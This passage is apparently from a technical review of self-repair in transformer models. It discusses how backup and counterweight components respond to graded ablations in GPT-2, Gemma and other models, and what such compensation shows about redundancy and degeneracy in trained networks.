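Ablating to λ = 0 raises all three contributions by 1. Measuring the intact contribution identifies the negative component, but telling the dormant-looking line from the switch requires a measurement at another strength.

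The same line is implicit in Gong and colleagues' proof that some backups are undetectable in the intact model. In their example, they multiply the backup's activation b by (1 − q), where q is 1 with the primary heads present and 0 without them. If b is 1 and q can fall gradually, the backup contributes 1 − q, which is the first column of the table with q in place of λ, so the proof doesn't depend on a switch.

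This also narrows the disagreement. In the first column, the coupling to the core, but not the support for the answer, was present all along. Under both accounts, the component contributes nothing to the intact model's answer, but they differ on what partial damage would do.

### Where ordinary ablations fall on the scale

Any replacement value v for a core neuron corresponds to some strength:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

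If the activations on the two statements are 5 and 1, common replacements give the following strengths. The average of 3.5 and the resampled value of 4.6 are made up for the example.

| Replacement | Value | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the pair | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Mean ablation | 3.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Resample ablation | 4.6 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

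Zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement. On the false statement it makes the signal stronger than normal, because 0 is further from 5 than the usual value of 1 is. The two strengths average to zero, so a mean over both kinds of statement can make it look as if ablation removed the signal, even though it did not do so on either prompt.

Mean ablation is close to neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but not for every pair. The formula divides by Δ, so a pair whose two activations are close together can get an extreme strength, and Ahmad and colleagues found strengths as extreme as 5.1. Resampling from the same task takes the replacement from a prompt with either the same verdict or the opposite one, so the signal either barely changes or reverses. Resampling from unrelated text is like zero ablation with added noise if the neuron's average on that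 text is close to zero.

In all three methods, the data rather than the experimenter determine the strength, so a component with a perfectly regular response would seem to repair a lot on one prompt and nothing on the next. This could explain part of the scatter that Rushing and Nanda found on ordinary text, though Ahmad and colleagues tested the idea only on their own two tasks.

### Results on the true-or-false task

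The researchers chose the later components from the weights alone. They looked for neurons, and for single directions in the outputs of attention heads and MLP layers, that strongly promote or suppress words about truth, such as "genuine", "wrong" or "fake". They fixed this list before running any graded test. The core's output could reach 81 of the components on the list.

Of these 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this list, since choosing components differently could give a different mix.

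One of the strongest counterweights was neuron 38.7088 in Gemma, which promotes "wrong". Its total contribution over the two statements was −2.1 in the intact model and about +1.1 with the core fully reversed. It then restored 17% of the lost score on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama contributed under 2% of the remaining score on true statements, and the one in Qwen still opposed the right verdict.

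Ahmad and colleagues compared predicted and observed crossing points for 53 components. Of these, 32 crossed zero only beyond λ = −1, so a complete swap with the partner statement would have weakened their opposition or support without reversing it.

The researchers fitted each line to the results at λ = +1, 0 and −1, with one slope for both kinds of statement and a separate constant for each. They then ran the models at +0.5 and −0.5 and compared the results with the lines' predictions. R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a prediction no better than the average result, was 0.65 in Mistral, 0.80 in Gemma and 0.90 in the other two models. The typical error was 9% of a component's range. With a single constant for both kinds of statement, R² in Mistral was −0.41, which is worse than predicting the average every time.

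This is good evidence for a gradual response, but weaker evidence for a straight line. The new points lay between those used for the fit, so any smooth curve fitted to the same data would have predicted them fairly well. Linear interpolation between the nearest measured points had about a quarter of the straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had even less. The curvature is real but small, and allowing for it changed the slopes by less than their standard errors.

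The results are also averages over about 480 to 600 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly, but at a different strength for each pair, the average would still rise smoothly. The fit is therefore evidence against a switch with one threshold shared by all pairs, but weaker evidence about what happens on a single prompt.

### Predicting the slope from the weights

If the coupling is a fixed property of the network, there should be some sign of it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely each later component's input weights align with the vector the core neuron writes, compared with 2,000 random sets of input weights from the same layer. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

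Sixteen components on the original list come too early in the network to receive the core's output. One of these, in Qwen, had one of the highest alignment scores in the study but a slope near zero. Thirteen of the sixteen had smaller slopes than their alignment would predict, as expected if the measured slope depends on the core's output actually reaching the component.

The alignment is unsigned, so it can't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also tracks the size of a component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it tracks γ. The two are hard to separate because, under the law, the intact contribution is own + γ. Refitting the slopes without the intact run left correlations of 0.43 to 0.83. The weights therefore roughly rank components by how strongly they depend on the core, which would help an experimenter choose where to look before an ablation.

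The base versions of the models showed the same response, so instruction tuning didn't create the coupling.

### Which IOI heads follow the law

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 small, using a task and components that other researchers had already chosen. They paired each IOI sentence with a copy that swapped the two names. The core was name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the later components were ten heads in layers 10 and 11.

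| Head | Role | γ | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, according to Ahmad and colleagues | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
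| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights, but not all of them oppose the answer in the intact model. Head 10.0, a name mover, supports "Mary" throughout, and its support grows when the signal from the other two name movers weakens.

The result covers only half of the eight documented backups. Heads 10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9 follow the law, while 10.1 and 10.6 have slopes too small to distinguish from zero. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as the core, so its output can't reach them. Ahmad and colleagues credit Wang and colleagues with classing head 11.6 as a backup, but it isn't one of the 26 heads in the original circuit. Gong and colleagues separately identified it as a likely backup.

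The tiny slopes for 10.1 and 10.10 agree with the finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that removing these heads has about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Head 10.6 is harder to classify. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from +0.07 to +0.21 after an ablation. But they zeroed all three name movers and measured what the head writes to the output, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two of them and measured the head's total effect. A head that switches on would have stayed flat and then risen, but 10.6 stayed flat across the whole range from +1 to −1.

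The curved response of head 11.10 depended on head 10.7. Altering 10.7 together with the core made the response of 11.10 nearly straight and almost quadrupled its slope. McDougall and colleagues had already found that 10.7 weakens the prediction that 11.10 responds to, so the slope of 11.10 can't be measured properly while 10.7 is free to change.

On this task, alignment with the weights that form a head's query predicted the size of its slope, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but alignment with the key and value weights did not. Queries determine where a head attends, so this fits the earlier evidence that the name movers affect later heads by changing where those heads attend.

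The number of heads that fit depends on which partner run supplies the replacement values. The table uses values from an intact partner run. With values from a partner run whose core had also been altered, as on the true-or-false task, all ten slopes were significant, although the lines predicted new points less well. The separation between heads that the core can reach and those it can't is also somewhat fragile. When the researchers left out the intact run, one unreachable head, 8.10, had a significant slope and two reachable heads no longer did.

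### Turning the name movers down

Gong and colleagues also ran a graded test on the same circuit, although they prefer to describe compensation as recruitment. They scaled down the output of all three name movers in steps of 25% and measured the size of the eight documented backups' outputs relative to the intact model. They then removed a backup and measured how much the logit difference fell.

| Name-mover output removed | Size of backups' output | Loss from removing a backup | Size of random heads' output |
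|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.047 | 1.000 |
| 25% | 1.038 | 0.062 | 1.002 |
| 50% | 1.077 | 0.076 | 1.003 |
| 75% | 1.114 | 0.090 | 1.005 |
| 100% | 1.150 | 0.104 | 1.006 |

Both measures rise by almost the same amount with each additional 25% of damage, with no sign of a threshold. Removing the name movers one at a time, starting with the most important, gave a similar progression of 1.000, 1.031, 1.082 and 1.150.

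The backups were also writing substantial outputs before the ablation, since the size of those outputs grew by only 15% afterward. But their combined direct contribution to the logit difference roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Much of the change must therefore come from what the heads write rather than how much. This would be expected if the name movers normally steer the backups' attention away from "Mary".

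These figures are more direct evidence for a gradual response than for a fixed opposition. They are averages over eight heads, and Ahmad and colleagues found that some of those heads barely respond to the two name movers in layer 9. Scaling a head towards zero also moves it a different distance along the λ scale on each prompt, so the 25% steps aren't equal steps in signal strength. Still, a backup that switched on only when its primary failed completely would not produce this table.

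### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Researchers can only infer from ablation experiments what a component was doing beforehand. Patrawala and colleagues avoided this limit by comparing the vectors from neighbouring layers in intact models. They measured cosine similarity over about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is +1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

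In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. Layers further apart were mostly at right angles or reinforced each other. A value of −0.2 is far from zero for these models' vectors, which have thousands of dimensions. For two independent random vectors with 4,096 dimensions, cosine similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so even −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below zero.

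A negative similarity could have a common cause, such as earlier information that both layers respond to. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed the input of the later layer. If the earlier layer normally adds the vector a, they supplied

(1 + α) · a

with α between −1 and +1. At α = +1 the later layer received twice the normal vector and opposed it more strongly. As α fell, the opposition weakened along a nearly straight line. At α = −1, with the earlier layer's vector missing entirely, the similarity became positive in some layers, most clearly early in the network. The later layer was then writing some of what the earlier one would have written.

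This is the same pattern as a counterweight shifting from opposition to support. However, Patrawala and colleagues caution that a layer never receives such inputs in normal use, and that the support could come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the normal correction.

They also measured how a layer responds to very small changes in its input, along the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's vector was strongest. Together these accounted for at least 15% of its variance. Along many of them the response was close to −1, so the later layer cancelled an added unit completely. Along others it was about +0.5, so the layer strengthened what it received. The correction is therefore selective, and it was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation than on ordinary words such as "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible features and the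 next removes those that don't fit the context, but they haven't tested this.

The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was absent after 5% of training, visible in the middle layers by 21%, and stronger and more widespread later. Two OLMo 2 models showed the same pattern. The architecture didn't change during training, so the opposition must be learned.

This kind of compensation was missing from two model families, GPT-2 and Phi. Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout as a possible reason, since both families apply it after attention and MLP layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produces backups, so dropout may encourage one kind of compensation and discourage another. No controlled experiment has tested either suggestion.

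This correction between neighbouring layers is absent from GPT-2, and GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads, so backups can evidently exist without it. The study establishes that later layers in several modern models constantly oppose part of what they receive. Removing a layer from one of these models will therefore reduce this opposition, even if the model has no backups.

### One law and several mechanisms

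Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues reply that it does have one, a coupling that exists before any ablation. Their results support this as a description of the way many components respond, but those components may still respond through different mechanisms.

Heads 10.7 and 11.2 both have negative slopes, but when the name movers weaken, 10.7 suppresses "Mary" less, while 11.2 copies "Mary" more. An equation with a negative γ describes both responses. Repair by the final normalisation doesn't require any component to respond, though its share was small on the true-or-false task.

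The scale depends on having a partner prompt with the opposite answer. True-or-false statements and IOI sentences have natural partners, but ordinary paragraphs used for next-word prediction don't. Ahmad and colleagues show in theory that the approach can extend to more than two possible answers, with a separate scale for each later component. They haven't tested this extension, and in their main task they read a single word of output from models whose later components they had chosen for their connection with truth.

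The law also holds only between λ = +1 and λ = −1. Beyond full reversal the responses level off, and only 10 of the 68 components still followed their fitted lines. On IOI, mean ablation put name mover 9.6 outside this range for 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9. In those cases, a line fitted inside the range doesn't reliably predict the result of an ordinary ablation.

The clearest evidence against the account would be a component that is uncoupled from the primary in the intact model and starts supporting the answer only after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues call this genuine gating and say their work doesn't rule it out. Finding such a component would require measuring close to λ = +1, where a counterweight responds to a slight weakening of the signal but a gated component doesn't.

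## What backup and suppression show about redundancy in trained networks

A network that keeps working after losing a component is redundant, either because it contains spare copies of the component or because parts with other functions can also do the component's job. Backup heads fit the second description much better.

### Duplicates and degenerate parts

Biologists distinguish these situations as redundancy and degeneracy. Redundancy in the strict sense means duplication, where the parts are interchangeable. Degeneracy means that parts which aren't interchangeable can still produce the same output. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) applies this distinction to the control of movement and credits it to the neuroscientists Edelman and Tononi.

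A single test can't distinguish redundancy from degeneracy, in which different components produce similar output. Two mechanisms in the crab's stomach circuits use different neurons to produce comparable rhythms. A sensory signal affects both in much the same way, but a hormone makes them diverge, so an experimenter who tried only the sensory signal would have taken them for duplicates. Paclet and Duprat therefore argue that a system is degenerate only in relation to a particular output and a particular disturbance.

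A narrow test can also make a part look useless. Cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, seemed to have no effect on behaviour until researchers tested each side separately.

The same applies to two attention heads when removing either one leaves a task score unchanged. Removing one is harmless on every text if the heads are duplicates, but if they are degenerate, it does harm on the texts where they differ. The heads may overlap only on that task. For example, one might copy people's names and the other capitalised words. Both would produce "Mary" on IOI sentences but have little in common elsewhere.

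The IOI backups are better described as degenerate than as duplicates of the name movers or of one another, because different heads can each supply the answer. Before the knockout, some copied both names and one favoured the wrong name. They also differ in how much they respond to losing the name movers.

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that training is unlikely to select perfectly redundant modules. If two heads did the same thing on every text, training could make one of them do something else useful without hurting performance. They thought redundancy was more likely to appear when researchers study only part of the training data or one subtask. IOI sentences are a very small part of what GPT-2 small learned to predict, so heads that differ on ordinary text could easily behave similarly on them.

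### Dropout as the origin of backups

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. A network that relies on one route to the answer makes worse predictions whenever dropout damages that route, so training should encourage it to develop a second one. If dropout is the main cause of compensation, models trained without it should show little compensation.

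Networks can develop backup behavior without dropout. Chinchilla and the Pythia models were trained without it, yet they compensate for removed components, and the Pythia models do so on the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for compensation, though it could still increase the number or strength of backups in GPT-2. Standard dropout zeroes scattered values, so the model rarely if ever loses a whole head during training. To measure dropout's contribution, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compare the backups.

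### Iterative inference

Another explanation, iterative inference, came from research on residual networks in 2017 and 2018. In this view, the residual stream holds a provisional estimate of the output, and each layer reduces the remaining error. In a circuit like the IOI circuit, by contrast, layers supply intermediate results that particular later layers depend on.

A small model shows why this would produce self-repair. Suppose that the correct score is 10, the estimate starts at 0, and each of five layers closes 40% of the remaining gap:

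contribution of a layer = 0.4 · (10 − estimate so far)

The five layers contribute 4, 2.4, 1.44, 0.86 and 0.52, for a final score of 9.22. Without the first layer, the other four contribute 4, 2.4, 1.44 and 0.86, for a score of 8.70. Removing a layer that contributed 4 therefore lowers the score by only 0.52, because the later layers compensate for 87% of its contribution. These layers were all active before the removal, and each contributes more when the earlier layers contribute less.

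The model also predicts that swapping two layers changes nothing and that running one layer twice brings the score slightly closer to 10. However, it assumes that every layer can compute the correct score independently, which is a strong assumption for a real network.

Rushing and Nanda apply the idea to copying names. An early component writes a signal that a name is needed. The first head that can supply the name does so, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete. If researchers ablate that head, the original signal remains and a later head responds to it.

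Two experiments provide preliminary evidence. In one, researchers added a head's output to the residual stream that the same head reads. Some heads, such as 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, then contributed less to the answer, in proportion to the amount added. This would make sense if a head's output included a signal that its task was complete. But other heads contributed more, and some showed a mixture of both responses.

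In the other experiment, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The backups began to copy names, so both groups can respond to the same input. As Rushing and Nanda note, this is equivalent to zeroing all the heads and MLP layers in between, so it resembles the original knockout and adds only modest evidence.

A completion signal could also inhibit the backups, since McDougall and colleagues found that the prediction of "Mary" is not the main cause of the inhibition. But nobody has identified such a signal.

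Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis. In their informal observations, previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads are also hard to explain, because they belong to a circuit with distinct stages that can't easily be repeated at every layer. The hypothesis may therefore describe some tasks, such as copying a name to the output, but not others.

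### Heads that serve other purposes

Iterative inference explains why a later head would respond to a missing contribution, but not why GPT-2 small has so many heads that can copy a name. The simplest explanation is that these heads are useful outside the IOI task. Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers copying names on more general text without any ablation, so these heads may be ordinary copying heads that only look like backups on IOI.

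On this account, backup heads can arise without the model being trained to withstand damage. Ordinary text repeats words in many situations, so several heads learn to copy, each in its own circumstances. Removing the name movers just redirects some of these heads to "Mary". This would also explain why the backups behaved so differently before the knockout.

If the account is right, removing only a backup head should worsen the model's predictions on some ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda don't report how often backup heads copy names in such text, so it's unclear how much of what these heads normally do is name copying.

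Repair by negative heads can be a side effect in the same way, because head 10.7 has less to suppress without the name movers. Rushing and Nanda add that ablation can put a model in internal states that no input would produce. A model is not trained to respond to such states, so some apparent repair may have no function.

### Deleting, swapping and repeating layers

Experiments on whole layers test how far redundancy extends and whether the predictions of iterative inference hold. Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted layers from language models and swapped neighbouring ones. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, report that 72% to 95% of predictions survived when the affected layers were in the middle of the network. The first and last layers were much more sensitive.

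Lad and colleagues proposed four stages to explain the difference. Early layers assemble tokens into meaningful units, middle layers build features, later layers combine predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result. If so, a model could lose one of several layers in the same stage but not the only layer that does a particular job. In 2025, Sun and colleagues found that language models could lose some middle layers without failing, but that repeating a single layer severely damaged performance.

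*Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) reports similar tests on six tabular models, which are transformers that receive labelled rows of data and predict the labels of new rows. The researchers skipped, swapped and repeated layers on 49 classification tasks. The table compares their results with those from language models and with the predictions of the five-layer example.

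| Change | Five-layer example | Language models | Tabular models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an early layer | Small loss | Large loss | Large loss in most models |
| Delete a middle layer | Small loss | Usually a small loss | Little or no loss |
| Swap neighbouring layers | No loss | Usually a small loss in the middle | Generally a clear loss |
| Repeat a layer | Slight gain | Severe loss | Slight gain in some models |

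Language models tolerate swapping but not repetition. Some tabular models benefit from repetition, but most don't tolerate swapping, so neither kind of network fully fits the simple model.

If deleting a layer only slightly worsens the final prediction, later layers could have repaired the damage, or the deleted layer could have contributed little. To distinguish these cases, Rezaei Balef and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer and measured prediction quality at every depth. After they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dropped at the next layer and then recovered, most clearly in the model TabPFN(v2). Damage from skipping the first layer mostly remained, but two models that process the table extensively before their first main layer were less sensitive to losing it.

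The researchers also trained three small models from scratch. One had six layers, one had a single layer, and one applied a single layer six times. The repeated-layer model performed almost as well as the six-layer model while using 20% as many parameters, but the model that applied its single layer once was clearly worse. Repeating one layer can therefore replace several distinct layers, but applying it once isn't enough. Even if a network can lose any one of its later layers, it may still need most of them.

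This result shows what a looped model can learn, but it doesn't show how the larger models work. The larger models are sensitive to swapping layers, which suggests that training has adapted neighbouring layers to one another. These layers may have overlapping functions, but they aren't interchangeable.

### Overlapping damage in a single-cell model

Researchers have also reported redundancy in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, removed groups of features from its internal activations. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts. The measure was

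ratio = effect of removing the features together / sum of their separate effects

The median ratio was 0.74 for pairs. It averaged 0.59 for seven triplets whose features belonged to the same biological pathway, such as cell division, and was 0.56 for one triplet that mixed two pathways. Across about 5,000 effects on later features, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and 0.14% were larger than that sum. Kendiukhov interprets these results as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed.

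Backups would produce the opposite pattern, a ratio above 1, as the inputs to an OR gate do. The ratio was nearly 2 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and backups together. A ratio below 1 is more typical of parts that depend on one another, such as the two inputs to an AND gate, for which it is 0.5.

The ratios may also partly reflect the scale used to measure effects. In another experiment in the same paper, Kendiukhov uses Cohen's d, which divides the average change by its standard deviation. Suppose two features have equal and independent effects. Removing both doubles the average change but multiplies the standard deviation by √2, so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. For three features it is 1/√3, or 0.58. If the group ablations use the same scale, features with no overlap could produce ratios very close to the reported ones.

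### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Networks can also recover when the damage is in the input. Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers on arithmetic sequences such as "2, 4, 6, 8", then corrupted some of the numbers and asked for the next one. Their 10-layer model had seen only clean sequences in training, but it was still right half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. Further training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted raised this tolerance from 40% to 90%.

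To trace the recovery, the researchers ran corrupted sequences and restored clean activations at one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from restoring the position where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed a similar shift on question-answering tasks.

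Removing half or even all of the eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model left its accuracy close to normal. This result is an average over the layers tested, so removing heads from one particular layer could still lower accuracy a lot.

Garg and Beck call this recovery "related but distinct" from self-repair after ablation. The redundancy may be mostly in the input, because in a sequence that rises by a constant amount, any two neighbouring numbers that survive are enough to work out the rule. A network could therefore recover the answer without any spare components.

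### A search that found no backup

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) provides the clearest negative result, in a study of the distinction between living agents and things. It compares prompts that call for a person, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", with prompts that call for a thing, such as "The bridge was flooded by the". The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

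They studied GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. In each model, they ranked the connections between components using a variant of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and clean activations. They then took the smallest circuit that reached a faithfulness of 0.85, where 1 matches the model's response to the "person" prompt and 0 matches its response to the "thing" prompt. The circuit contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and about 7% to 13% in the other models.

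Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections removed nearly all of the behaviour, while ablating other sets of 20 high-ranking connections left faithfulness at 0.58 or more. Punzo and colleagues then looked for a backup circuit by deleting either the top 20 connections or the whole circuit, rerunning the search on what was left, and recording the highest faithfulness any new circuit achieved.

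| Model | Original circuit | Full model with top 20 ablated | Best new circuit without top 20 | Best new circuit without original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.0004 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.0002 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.00007 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.00003 |

The search found no strong, compact backup in any of the four models. Ablating the top 20 connections already gives strong evidence against one, because a backup that took over automatically would have kept the full model's score up. By comparison, removing the three name movers from GPT-2 small lowered its IOI score by only 5% to 11%.

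Even so, the animacy result doesn't exclude redundancy spread across many components. Punzo and colleagues point out that a backup might consist of a much larger set of connections, or might appear only with different prompts or a different measure of success. Removing the whole circuit would also remove any backups it already contained.

Whether a backup can compensate also depends on where the ablation occurs. One of the most important connections in these circuits runs from the input to the first MLP layer, where information about the verb is already available. The ablation replaces the signal on this connection with its value from the "thing" prompt. Later components receive information about the wrong verb, so even a working backup could produce the wrong answer. Removing the name movers on IOI, by contrast, leaves the names available for other heads to copy.

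The models also seem to have other ways of making the distinction. Punzo and colleagues tested the original circuits on sentences from another dataset, with named people and things as the possible answers. The circuits chose correctly 5% to 52% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% for the full models. On those sentences, the models must have relied partly on connections outside the circuits.
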